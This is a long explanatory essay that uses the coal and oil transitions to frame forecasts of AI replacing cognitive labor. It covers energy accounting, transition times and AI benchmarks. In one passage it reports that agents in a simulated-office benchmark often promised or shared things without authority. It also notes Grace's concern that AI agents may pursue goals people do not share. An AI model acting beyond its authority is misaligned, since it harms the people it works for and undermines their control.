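# Lessons from the Coal and Oil Transitions for Forecasting When AI Replaces Cognitive Labor

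## How coal and oil replaced muscle, and why forecasters compare AI with them

Between about 1700 and 1960, engines burning coal and oil took over most of the physical work of people and animals, in two overlapping waves. Coal and the steam engine came first, mainly in Britain, and drove pumps, mills and railways. Oil and the internal combustion engine came later, mainly in the United States, and replaced horses on roads and in fields. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) study this history because physical work once held roughly the place in the economy that thinking holds now. Almost every trade needed it, and people and animals supplied nearly all of it.

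### The economy of muscle, wood, wind and water

Before fossil fuels, people got most of their energy from plants that had recently grown. Food fed the workers, hay and oats fed the horses and oxen, and wood heated the houses and furnaces. The historian E. A. (Tony) Wrigley called this the organic economy. It was limited by how fast plants turn sunlight into something useful, as Warde explains in *The organic economy* (2024). A hectare of land receives more than 50,000 gigajoules of sunlight a year, but plants capture only about 0.1% of it, and people cannot digest most of what grows. A well-fed adult eats about 4 gigajoules of food a year. In Europe, firewood supplied about half of the energy consumed, and food for people and fodder for livestock supplied most of the rest.

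Land therefore limited how much an economy could produce, and Adam Smith and David Ricardo concluded that growth had to stop at some point. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley estimated that the plants of early modern England and Wales might have captured at most as much energy each year as 56 million tons of coal contain, and he thought the practical limit was much lower. By the 1850s, England and Wales were burning roughly 56 million tons of coal a year.

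Muscle was also hard to concentrate. When a carter harnessed more horses to a load, each extra horse soon did no more than lighten the work of the others, and every horse needed land to grow its feed. Overland transport was therefore expensive, and most cities had at most a few tens of thousands of people. Windmills and watermills helped where there was wind or falling water, but in the 1560s they supplied only about 1% of the energy consumed in England and Wales.

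### Coal and steam in Britain

Coal replaced firewood well before it replaced muscle. Londoners burned it in their hearths, and salt boilers and dyers burned it under their pans and vats. It overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century, and Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* attributes this to demand for heat, since there were no steam engines yet. (Worldwide, coal passed wood and other plant fuels only in the late 1880s, according to estimates by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil cited in Penn State's *Energy Transitions*.) By 1700 coal supplied half the energy in England and Wales, but it did not do the work of horses because nobody could yet turn heat into motion on a useful scale.

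In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down. The economist Brad DeLong, in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026), puts the efficiency of Newcomen's engines at 0.5% around 1750, meaning that they turned one part in 200 of the coal's heat into work. Such engines were economical mostly at coal mines, where coal was almost free.

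In 1769 James Watt patented a steam engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. By 1800 his engines had reached about 2% efficiency. Earlier engines had only moved a pump rod up and down, but after 1780 builders also made engines that turned wheels, and these were soon adapted to drive factories and locomotives. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 and the Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Railways were expensive to build, but they carried goods at a fraction of the cost of a wagon, as Warde notes.

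Watt sold engines by comparing them with horses. According to DeLong, Watt watched a mill horse walk around a circle with a 12-foot radius about 2.4 times a minute, and judged that it pulled with 180 pounds of force. The horse therefore walked about 181 feet and did some 32,600 foot-pounds of work each minute. Watt rounded this to 33,000 foot-pounds a minute (550 a second) to define his unit, the horsepower. A mine owner could then work out how many horses an engine would replace.

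Wrigley's estimates, from an article for VoxEU, give the long view. As shares of all the energy that England and Wales consumed, they come to:

| Decade | People | Draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 23% | 32% | 33% | 1% | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 16% | 19% | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| 1800–09 | 8% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 4% | 3% | 0.1% | 1% | 92% |

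These shares include fuel burned to heat homes as well as fuel burned in engines, so nobody can use them alone to date the replacement of muscle. The energy that people and draught animals consumed rose from about 60,000 terajoules a year in the 1700s to about 118,000 in the 1850s, even as their share fell from over a third to about 6%. For a century and a half, coal mostly added to muscle rather than replacing it. A forecaster who saw only the falling share could easily have made the mistake of predicting a shrinking workforce.

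### Oil and the internal combustion engine in the United States

Much work still required horses after the steam engine arrived. An engine with its boiler, water and coal was too heavy for most fields and streets, and trains carried goods only as far as the station. In 1915, two centuries after Newcomen's steam engine, American farms still had about 26.5 million horses and other equines, according to a count DeLong quotes from the journalist Annie Lowrey.

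Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859. For decades it was used mainly to make kerosene for lamps, and it took about fifty years from its first commercial production to reach a tenth of the energy market. Oil became a rival to the horse with the internal combustion engine, which burns its fuel inside the cylinder, needs no boiler and is light enough to travel with its load. Nikolaus Otto built a successful one in 1876, and Karl Benz patented a motor car in 1886. Henry Ford's Model T went on sale in 1908 and his mass-produced Fordson tractor in 1917.

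Rudolf Diesel's engine, which ran successfully in 1897, compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. It suited heavy loads, first in ships and later in trucks and large tractors. During the 1940s and 1950s, American railroads replaced their steam locomotives with diesels. This differed from the tractor's replacement of the horse because one engine was replacing another, and the railroads already had tracks and freight and were used to working with machines.

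### General-purpose technologies, substitutes and complements

Economists class steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity as it spread but added no further growth once everyone had it, though the gain remained. A general-purpose technology has longer-lived effects because it leads to new products, processes and ways of organizing a business. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds that such a technology often brings a new method of inventing things, and thinks AI probably qualifies.

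Two inputs are substitutes when a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements when it raises that demand. In *Are Humans 21st Century's Coal?*, the economist Ariel Karlinsky (2024) uses the tractor to show that a machine can be both. A tractor does the work of dozens of farm workers, so it substitutes for them. But it also needs a driver, engineers, factory workers, mechanics and salespeople, so it complements their labor. Engines took over the pulling and lifting and left people to steer, tend and decide. Some economists see AI as different largely because it might do that kind of work too.

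### What AI would be replacing

Cognitive labor substitution means AI doing paid mental work that people would otherwise do. Forecasters can measure it by tasks, hours or the wage bill. If a shop uses AI to write product descriptions it would never have paid anyone to write, the AI has replaced no labor, just as a steam pump replaced no horses in a mine too deep for horses to drain.

At the end of 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out work in many steps, do a good deal of cognitive work but are not yet dependable enough to do most jobs unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the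 company's estimate that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models routine work from the research institute Epoch AI. The best two met 65% of the standard for human employees on average, and did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated office for a day. The best agent completed 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% all three times, often because it promised or shared something without authority. Those rates probably understate ordinary performance, since every task was one that some leading model had failed. The average agent did better than professionals in the same role on everything except discretion, where it did no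 better.

### Who makes the comparison, and what for

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, calls AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor". This comparison with industry makes up about half of Grace's explanation of why AI is more worrying than earlier technologies. So far, useful thinking has come from human brains, which multiply slowly, and more people add to the demand for thinking as well as the supply. Tools help, but a brain still has to use them. Once factories can produce thinking, it will be far more abundant and far cheaper. Who owns it will also change. Everyone is born with one brain's worth of thought and keeps some of it to follow politics or negotiate on their own behalf, which gets harder against someone who commands vastly more.

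The other half of Grace's explanation is that AI agents may act on their own goals, which people do not know and may not share. This has no parallel in coal, since steam engines had no goals. Grace thinks an abundance of cheap cognitive labor would be good by itself, and that the danger lies in all these changes arriving together. Grace's argument is about what kind of event AI is and includes no rates or dates.

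Ben Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies transform economies, armies and politics, but frictions and barriers usually make the change very gradual and staggered. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) likewise writes in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that steam and electricity had big effects on productivity after a substantial lag. Garfinkel adds that if AI ends up replacing human labor in most domains, it would be a revolutionary technology, and the closest precedents would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

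AI could be an ordinary general-purpose technology and a revolution, one after the other, so the distinction is hard to use. Forecasters who treat AI as another electricity will look up how long electricity took to be adopted. Those who expect a revolution have at most two precedents and will trust past adoption times much less. The coal record is useful to both groups because steam was an ordinary general-purpose technology with slow early gains and also part of the Industrial Revolution.

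Karlinsky worries that AI may cause unemployment. Economists usually reply that machines create work as well as destroy it, and Karlinsky accepts that this has held so far. But coal was once indispensable too, and a scholar of the time could have cited its history to dismiss talk of "coal unemployment". Oil, gas, nuclear, solar and wind power have since replaced coal almost completely in developed countries. Karlinsky asks whether AI will affect workers as the tractor did, or replace them as natural gas replaced coal, and leaves the question open.

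Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, also compares workers to coal but draws the opposite conclusion. In a note that Fortune (2026) reported, Slok points out that when steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, Britain burned more of it. Slok expects this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, to apply to lawyers, accountants and consultants. As AI makes their work cheaper, clients will buy more of it and employment will grow. Slok and Karlinsky reach different conclusions because they are looking at different periods, Slok at one when engines still needed coal and Karlinsky at one when other fuels could replace it. Comparing workers to coal therefore can't predict what will happen to employment unless we also know whether AI will still need workers.

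Lowrey tells readers to ask whether they are coal or a horse, the animal that the engine simply replaced. DeLong answers that occupations able to use AI as a complement look like coal in the short to medium run, but that any given bundle of tasks may become horse-like later. Kishtainy recalls the handloom weavers of Manchester, skilled people whose wages collapsed when machines took over weaving, though unlike horses they could at least look for another trade. Workers can also be compared with land, which in Wrigley's account was the one input that nobody could expand, so it held back everything else until coal offered a way around it. Grace comes close to this comparison by describing human brains as a bottleneck. It draws attention to how much faster an economy could grow without the bottleneck, while the comparisons with horses and weavers draw attention to who loses.

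### The order of steps in a forecast

Forecasters follow much the same steps whichever counterpart they prefer. They first choose a unit, because half of all tasks, half of all hours and half of all wages are different amounts of work. Next they measure how long coal and oil took to spread. They then look for what set the pace, including the price at which an engine became more economical than a horse or a worker, and the spending on mines, rails, roads and training that had to come before the engine was worth having. Finally, they use current figures on who uses AI, and for what, to estimate a range of dates for its spread.

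After estimating the dates, the forecaster turns to jobs and wages, and then to economic growth, which depends on how much of the work still has to wait for people. Law, regulation and organised interests can speed up or delay any of this, so the forecaster has to allow for them. Past forecasts of energy transitions provide a test of this method. In 2008 natural gas had about half the share of the world's energy that forecasters in the 1970s had expected.

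## Choosing what to count: fuel, useful work and machine thinking

By 1700, before Newcomen built his engine, the coal transition in England and Wales was half over if measured by fuel, but had not started if measured by loads moved and wheels turned. Both answers are right, so a forecaster has to choose a unit before looking up any dates. Forecasters of AI face the same choice, but they have more units to choose from and none has a long record.

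### From the mine to the lit room

Energy passes through several stages between nature and the user, and statisticians can count it at any of them. Primary energy is the energy people take from nature, such as the heat content of mined coal. Final energy is what the customer buys, such as petrol at the pump. Useful work is the part of that energy that does the job, such as turning a car's wheels, after the engine has lost the rest as heat. An energy service is what the customer wants the energy for, such as a lit room or a tonne moved one kilometre.

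The losses between stages are large. According to *Lessons from previous energy transitions* (Wayth, 2024), a petrol car needs three to four units of primary energy for each useful unit of motion, while an electric car needs only 1.1 to 1.2. If everyone switched to electric cars and drove as far as before, energy use for driving would fall steeply.

De Stercke (2014), in *Dynamics of Energy Systems*, reconstructed the world's energy accounts from 1900 to 2010 at several of these stages. In 2010 oil was far ahead of electricity as final energy. As useful work the two were about level, because electric motors and heaters waste much less than car engines do. The apparent speed of change depends on the unit too. Carbon emissions per unit of primary energy fell by about 0.33% a year over the period. Emissions from the fuels that customers burned, per unit of useful work, fell by 1.2% a year, and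 for lighting by 3.7%. (Some of that is bookkeeping, since a home that gives up coal for electricity moves its smoke to a power station, which this count leaves out.)

In the foreword to De Stercke's report, the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler warns that scholars see energy systems as slow to change partly because they tend to measure inputs. If he is right, the coal and oil transitions are weaker evidence that AI will spread slowly.

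Warr, Ayres and colleagues studied Austria, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States over about a century in *Energy Use and Economic Development*. Energy input per unit of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) fell throughout, but useful work per unit of GDP rose until the early 1970s and then began to fall. The choice of measure therefore changes the date when rich economies started to need less energy per dollar by some seventy years.

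### Hydro and nuclear electricity

Statisticians can measure a coal-fired power station's primary energy by the coal it burns, but a dam burns no fuel, so they need a convention for it. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) explains the two main ones. Under the substitution method, statisticians credit the dam with the fuel that a fossil power station would have burned to make the same amount of electricity. Under the physical energy content method, they count the electricity itself, or the heat for plants that make heat first, such as nuclear reactors.

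Under the substitution method, 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity from either a dam or a nuclear reactor counts as 250 TWh of primary energy, because a typical fossil power station, at about 40% efficiency, would need that much fuel to generate it (100 ÷ 0.40). Under the physical energy content method, the dam's electricity counts as 100 TWh but the reactor's counts as about 300 TWh, because reactors turn only about 33% of their heat into electricity.

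The choice is partly a matter of taste. The U.S. Department of Energy (2016) compared a fossil-equivalent figure of 9,510 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour with the 3,412 Btu that a kilowatt-hour contains, and concluded that neither was strictly more correct. American statisticians have since moved to the lower figure, as the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Changes to the Monthly Energy Review (MER)* explains. The Energy Institute, which compiles a standard set of world energy figures, has also dropped the substitution method.

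The choice of what to count can change the date of a transition. In 2025 solar power generated 8.7% of the world's electricity and nuclear power 8.8%, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), so solar was about to overtake nuclear in electricity generated. To overtake it in primary energy, as the institute now measures it, solar output would still have to triple. That would take about four more years at 2025's growth rate of 30%.

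The substitution method's conversion factor also changes over time. American fossil plants needed 10,333 Btu of fuel per kilowatt-hour in 2001 and 9,213 in 2017, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, so the method would show an 11% decline for a dam whose output stayed the same. Forecasters who measure AI's output in hours of human work run the same risk, because people with better tools need fewer hours to do the same work.

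### Dating the lighting transition twice

Economists have measured lighting unusually well, as both an energy use and a service. Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, compiled British figures for the amount of light people used, in lumen-hours, and for how much light they got from each kilowatt-hour. (A candle gives roughly a dozen lumens.) Dividing one by the other gives the energy that went into lighting, in the last column here:

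| Year | Light (trillion lumen-hours) | Lumen-hours per kWh | Energy for lighting (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.05 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 1850 | 0.35 | 190 | 1.8 |
| 1900 | 11 | 500 | 22 |
| 1950 | 250 | 11,600 | 22 |
| 2000 | 1,270 | 25,000 | 51 |

Between 1900 and 1950, the amount of light grew 23-fold while the energy used for lighting did not grow, because electric bulbs replaced flames. Lighting energy passed a tenth of its 2000 level before 1900, but the amount of light did so only after 1900. Fouquet and Pearson advise readers to trust only the orders of magnitude, but a 23-fold difference is large enough to remain clear even if the estimates are well off.

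Even the flat energy figure depends on where the count starts. The 22 TWh for 1950 is electricity at the socket. At the 20% efficiency that Fouquet and Pearson give for power in that year, generators burned something like 108 TWh of coal to supply it. (Gasworks also lost energy in turning coal into the gas of 1900, so this is a rough comparison.)

Prices diverged as well. From 1900 to 1950, the price of energy for lighting rose from 6 to 10 pence per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 money, while the price of a million lumen-hours fell from £276 to £10. For 1300 to 2000, Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* combines a tenfold fall in the price of fuel with a nearly 1,400-fold gain in efficiency. Someone who watched only fuel prices would have missed the efficiency gain and had trouble foreseeing demand. Total lighting grew 25,000-fold between 1800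 and 2000, according to *Seven centuries of energy services*, a later paper by Fouquet and Pearson, while the energy in the table grew less than 40-fold.

### Energy slaves

In 1940 the designer Buckminster Fuller introduced the "energy slave", meaning the amount of energy that does the work of one person. *The mind, but not the muscle*, by the cartoonist Stuart McMillen (2017), gives a popular version of the calculation. A person who spends 250 eight-hour shifts on an exercise machine, about a working year, produces about 500 megajoules (MJ), at an average of 69 watts. A litre of petrol contains about 35 MJ, so the year's effort equals the heat in 14 litres. The average American motorist burns that much in two days.

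This sum compares a person's work output with an engine's fuel input. If the engine turns 25% of its heat into motion, it needs 2,000 MJ of petrol, or nearly 60 litres, to do 500 MJ of work. If we compare inputs on both sides instead, an adult's food for the year, at about 4,000 MJ, matches 114 litres of petrol. All three answers are correct, but they differ by a factor of eight. People who use the concept also disagree about how hard the slave works. Fuller assumed a 40-hour week, while a Swiss exhibition in 2001 used a figure of 100 watts day and night, which comes to more than six times McMillen's figure.

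Even a careful version of this comparison leaves out most of what an employer pays for. Petrol does nothing without an engine and someone to control it. A bricklayer uses little energy in a day but makes many decisions about where bricks go, and the comparison counts only the energy. It also leaves out price. At a dollar a litre, 57 litres of petrol cost $57, while 2,000 hours of work at $15 an hour cost $30,000. That ratio of about 500 to 1 explains the appeal of engines far better than the energy figures do, yet bricklayers still have jobs. Estimates that equate an amount of computing with millions of workers have the same gaps.

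### Falling shares and growing amounts

Energy histories often measure each fuel as a share of total energy use, which shows coal replacing wood and oil replacing coal. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, in *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil*, argues that the total grew so much that use of the old fuels grew too. New energy sources often raised demand for the old ones. In the early twentieth century, British mines used more timber to hold up their tunnels than the country had burned for heat a century earlier. Electric light replaced the oil lamp, but car headlights alone now use more oil than the world economy did in 1900.

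Recent world figures support this. Energy supply passed 600 exajoules (EJ, each a billion gigajoules) in 2025. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that renewables added 3.3 EJ, oil 2.5, gas 2.4 and coal 1.1, with small gains for nuclear and hydro. Oil had overtaken coal by 1960, according to Wayth, but the world burned more coal in 2025 than in any earlier year.

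Fressoz goes too far when he writes that no energy source has ever become obsolete. Wayth points out that whale oil did. In *The trouble with transitioning*, the economic historian Adam Tooze accepts Fressoz's main argument but finds that particular sectors did replace one energy source with another. American transport went from animal feed to coal to petrol, and Britain has stopped generating electricity from coal. Other replacements look less complete. American households switched from coal to oil, gas and electricity, but power stations burned more and more coal to generate that electricity.

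A forecaster of AI should expect the same mixture. The total amount of human thinking could keep growing while particular occupations disappear. The human share of output doesn't show whether people are losing work. Suppose a firm's analysts write 100 reports a month. If AI adds 900 reports that nobody would have commissioned before, people write 10% of the total and every analyst is still busy. If the firm still wants only 100 reports and AI writes 90 of them, people also write 10%, but nine in ten analysts have nothing to do.

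### GDP per unit of energy

Some researchers divide GDP by energy use to look for signs of a technological revolution. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) reports that England and Wales produced about $0.21 of GDP per kilowatt-hour before industrialization. The figure fell to $0.11 early in the Industrial Revolution and later recovered only to about $0.13.

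Contucci and colleagues explain the fall in GDP per unit of energy by calling steam a "pre-scientific" technology. Owners installed engines because they were profitable, before anyone had the theory to make them efficient. Electrification and microelectronics came after the physics behind them, and no comparable fall followed. AI is also profitable, uses a lot of energy and has no settled theory, so they think the ratio could fall again for a time. In their alternative scenario, pressure for sustainability delays AI until its energy costs are manageable, and the ratio keeps rising.

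This is a lot to infer from one fall in one country. Steam differed from the later technologies in other ways, and cheap coal could account for much of the fall. Much of that coal supplied heat rather than powering steam engines, and people who can buy heat cheaply use more of it, however well physics is understood. Contucci and colleagues note that the ratio stayed stable in Italy, which industrialized later, but Italy also had little coal, so its record fits either explanation.

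The size of England's fall is also hard to apply to the world today. For the world's ratio to fall as far, energy use would have to rise by about 90% with no growth in GDP. That would be roughly another 550 EJ a year, whereas total world energy use grew by about 10 EJ in 2025. AI could badly strain electricity grids in some regions and still hardly change this ratio.

The choice of accounting method can change GDP per unit of energy even more. E&E News reported that American GDP per million Btu was $329 with renewable electricity counted at its fossil equivalent and $378 with the electricity counted directly, a 15% increase from the accounting change alone. Contucci and colleagues found the highest ratios in the poorest countries, where people do much of the work and the energy statistics omit what they eat. Adding 2.9 kilowatt-hours per person per day for food narrowed the gap with richer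 countries. A country that replaces labourers with machines can therefore appear to become less efficient because its statistics count the machines' energy but not the labourers' food.

### Units for AI work

Forecasters of AI can count several things, and most have a rough counterpart at a steam-powered mine:

| Unit | Counterpart at the mine | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Coal burned | Better chips do more work with less of it |
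| Computing operations | Heat in the boiler | A larger model may use more for the same answer |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Strokes of the pump | A long-winded model produces more of them |
| Spending | The coal bill | It can fall while use rises, if prices drop fast enough |
| Tasks completed | Water raised | It includes work nobody would have paid a person to do |
| Human hours replaced | Horses no longer needed | Someone has to estimate what people would otherwise have done |

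Electricity, operations and tokens are easy to meter and are the right units for planning power stations and chip factories. But they are poor measures of how much human work AI is doing, just as the energy used for lighting was a poor measure of the light produced. If programmers find a way to get the same answer with a tenth of the computing, the number of answers can rise tenfold while total computing stays flat. Electricity use also includes both training new models and running existing ones, so a company that trains a large model uses a great deal of electricity before the model has done anything for a customer.

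Forecasters can compare spending with wages, but spending combines price and quantity. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as many, spending halves. Completed tasks are a closer measure of useful work, provided that someone checks their quality and weights a tax return differently from a one-line email.

Only the hours of work that AI replaces, or the wages paid for them, directly measure the substitution of cognitive labor. They are also the hardest to observe, because nobody records the hours that people would have worked without AI. A forecast about employment still has to end in these units, so a forecaster who starts from tokens or electricity should spell out each conversion, including how much computing a task takes, how often the result is usable, and how many such tasks a person would otherwise have done.

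### METR's time horizon

The evaluation group METR has the best-known measure that links AI to human hours. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then give the tasks to an AI model and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, expresses difficulty in human time, though the model may need only minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had to add such tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the models. In January, METR (2026) had noted that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

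No energy technology improved nearly this fast, but a time horizon is a rating, like an engine's horsepower, and doesn't measure how widely AI is used or what it replaces. METR's tasks also cover mainly software engineering and research, and the highest figures come from tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

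A 50% success rate is low for most jobs. METR does not publish a time horizon at 99% reliability because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Because the horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at similar rates, METR expects the horizon at higher reliability, which is shorter, to follow a similar trend.

Simple algebra can convert a horizon into hours saved. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours, the model succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the person redoes the whole task after a failure, the average saving is *pH* − *c*. For a 27-hour task with *p* at one half and three hours of checking, AI saves 10.5 hours, or 39%. If checking takes 13.5 hours, it saves nothing. Software is often quick to check because it comes with automatic tests. Legal opinions have no such tests, so a careful reviewer may need nearly as long as the author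 did. A model with the same horizon in two professions can therefore save many hours in one and almost none in the other.

### The claim that machines will do 99.9% of cognitive work

*The Cognitive Revolution*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes a bold forecast by comparing cognitive work with physical work. According to the essay, physical work went from 99% biological to 99.9% machine in about two centuries. People did 99% of cognitive work a century ago, and the essay predicts that machines will do 99.9% of it in the near future because "machines will compute much much more", even though people will not think any less.

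Machines could reach 99.9% of all thinking without anyone stopping work. If human thinking stays constant, machines only have to do 999 times as much. Sequoia Capital counts route-finding, payroll and insurance pricing by computer as cognitive work and describes their growth in operations. By that measure, the forecast came true decades ago, and offices kept hiring afterwards. Today, a single data-centre chip does around a million billion operations a second, over 100,000 times as many as all eight billion people would manage if each did one sum a second.

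There is no accepted way to convert operations into thoughts or decisions, so counting those instead would not easily save the claim. Money does provide a common unit. Sequoia Capital suggests that cognitive and physical work might each account for about half of a $120 trillion world economy, and that mechanization of the cognitive half has barely started. Its essay therefore puts machines at the start of their takeover by value, even though they completed it long ago if we count operations.

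The 99.9% figure also has no bearing on wages or jobs. Sequoia Capital treats employment separately and expects people to move into new kinds of work, which may be right but needs other evidence. Human muscle accounts for a negligible share of the world's energy use, as the essay points out, yet builders, nurses and cooks still earn their living with their hands. Nobody could have predicted their numbers or wages from the share of energy that machines supply.

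## Measuring how long the coal and oil transitions took

Once forecasters have chosen a unit, they can measure how long a new technology took to replace an old one. Published figures for coal and oil range from 12 years to more than 200. Some of that spread is real, because replacing a locomotive is a smaller job than building a railway. The rest arises because researchers choose different start and end dates or count different things. A forecaster who applies one of these figures to AI has to know how the researcher measured it.

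### The logistic curve and Δt

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a chart of their share over time looks like a stretched S. *The Green Industrial Revolution* (Terzi and Fouquet, 2023) attributes much of this shape to price. At first, a few buyers pay extra for something the old technology can't do. Makers improve the product while serving these buyers, and most others switch once it costs no more than the old technology.

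Researchers usually describe the S with a logistic curve. Let *s* be the technology's share of the market, as a fraction of the share it will finally reach. Its odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), so a 10% share means odds of 1:9. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises by the same amount every year:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = (4.39 / Δt) × (*t* − *t*₀)

Here *t* is the year, *t*₀ is the year when the technology reaches half its final share, and Δt is the transition time, the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90% of that share. The constant 4.39 is the natural logarithm of 81, because the odds rise 81-fold between 10% and 90%, from 1:9 to 9:1.

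The formula also gives the time between other pairs of thresholds. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99 and takes 1.05 Δt, so researchers treat it as equal to the time from 10% to 90%. Going from 1% to 99% takes about twice as long. While the share is tiny, it grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, about 44% if Δt is 12 years and 6% if Δt is 80 years.

A logistic curve suits shares better than amounts. The share of mills with a steam engine can't pass 100%, but mills can keep adding engines. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies did not follow a logistic curve when the measure included how intensively people used them.

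### From wood to coal to oil

British households took more than 200 years to switch from wood to coal for heating, according to work by the energy historian Roger Fouquet that Chatham House cites. Visualizing Energy's *The price of household heating in England, 1300-2000* places the change in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but *Energy Transitions in History* (2013) places it in the seventeenth and eighteenth. Coal's share of all energy in England and Wales grew at a similar pace. Wrigley's estimates for the 1560s and 1850s imply a Δt of roughly 280 years. Coal use grew by only about 1.7% a year between 1560 and 1800, according to Soft Machines.

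Heating was a slow case even for Britain. Fouquet (2010), in *The Slow Search for Solutions*, examined British energy transitions by sector and service. On average, they took more than 100 years from invention to dominance, and the period of rapid spread took nearly 50. Fouquet (2016), in *Historical energy transitions*, reports that the fastest change in a single sector took 30 years and that changes across the whole economy took much longer.

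Vaclav Smil measures a global energy transition from the year a fuel reaches 5% of the world's supply. In Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, he dates that point to about 1840 for coal, which reached 25% in 1875 and 50% in 1900. Oil reached 5% in 1915, and its share grew at nearly the same pace.

Coal took 60 years to grow from 5% to 50% of the world's energy, but to convert that into a Δt we have to assume a final share. Δt was about 90 years if we assume 100%, but only about 57 years if we use the share of about 55% at which coal peaked in the 1910s. A forecaster in 1880 could not have known which to use, and nobody knows the final share for AI.

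Estimates also vary with the data used. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* puts coal at 9% of world energy in 1850 and 52% in 1910, which implies a Δt of about 110 years if the final share is 100%. Grubler (2012), in *Grand Designs*, fitted logistic curves to world data for 1850 to 1975 and got 120 years for coal's replacement of wood and other traditional fuels, and 80 years for the replacement of coal by oil, gas and electricity. Within a few years of the oil shocks, the shares almost stopped changing and the curves no longer fitted. Grubler calculated that at the pace since 1975, the world might need nearly 1,000 years to complete the transition.

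### Engines, cars and locomotives

Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam engines in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001). Capacity grew by about 5% a year up to 1830 and 6% a year afterwards, though the 1870 figure uses a rating that partly reflects better engines as well as more of them. Water power long remained cheaper for most users, and even in 1870 steam engines made up only about 2.5% of Britain's capital stock.

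These horsepower figures are amounts rather than shares, so Δt can't be calculated from them alone. According to later estimates by Crafts, which Grubler cites, steam took close to a century to reach half of Britain's installed horsepower, which it did in the 1860s. Electric motors took about 40 years to reach half of the installed horsepower in American industry, by the 1920s.

Some replacements were much faster. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet report in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that cars replaced horses with a Δt of 12 years, and that American railroads replaced steam locomotives in the same time. Electric light reached 80% of American lighting, measured in lumen-hours, within 25 years.

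Δt varies even more for single inventions within an industry. Grubler and colleagues cite two studies of 34 industrial innovations, in which Δt ranged from 2 years for tin cans in American brewing to 52 years for an electric humidity gauge in British weaving. The expected profit, the size of the investment and the industry together explained most of the variation. In one of the studies, an innovation that cost twice as much to install had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

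### Sovacool's ten fast transitions

Energy researchers disagree about whether long transitions are the rule. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, set the evidence for slow change beside ten fast cases, which together affected almost a billion people:

| Place | Change | Years from 1% to 25% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Flex-fuel cars | 1 |
| Kuwait | Crude oil | 2 |
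| Indonesia | Bottled-gas stoves | 3 |
| Denmark | Combined heat and power | 3 |
| Sweden | Efficient office lighting | 7 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 8 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 |
| France | Nuclear electricity | 11 |
| Ontario | Closing coal power stations | 11 (from 25% to zero) |
| United States | Air conditioning | 16 |

Natural gas rose from 5% of the Dutch energy supply at the end of 1965 to 50% by 1971, an increase that had taken coal 60 years worldwide.

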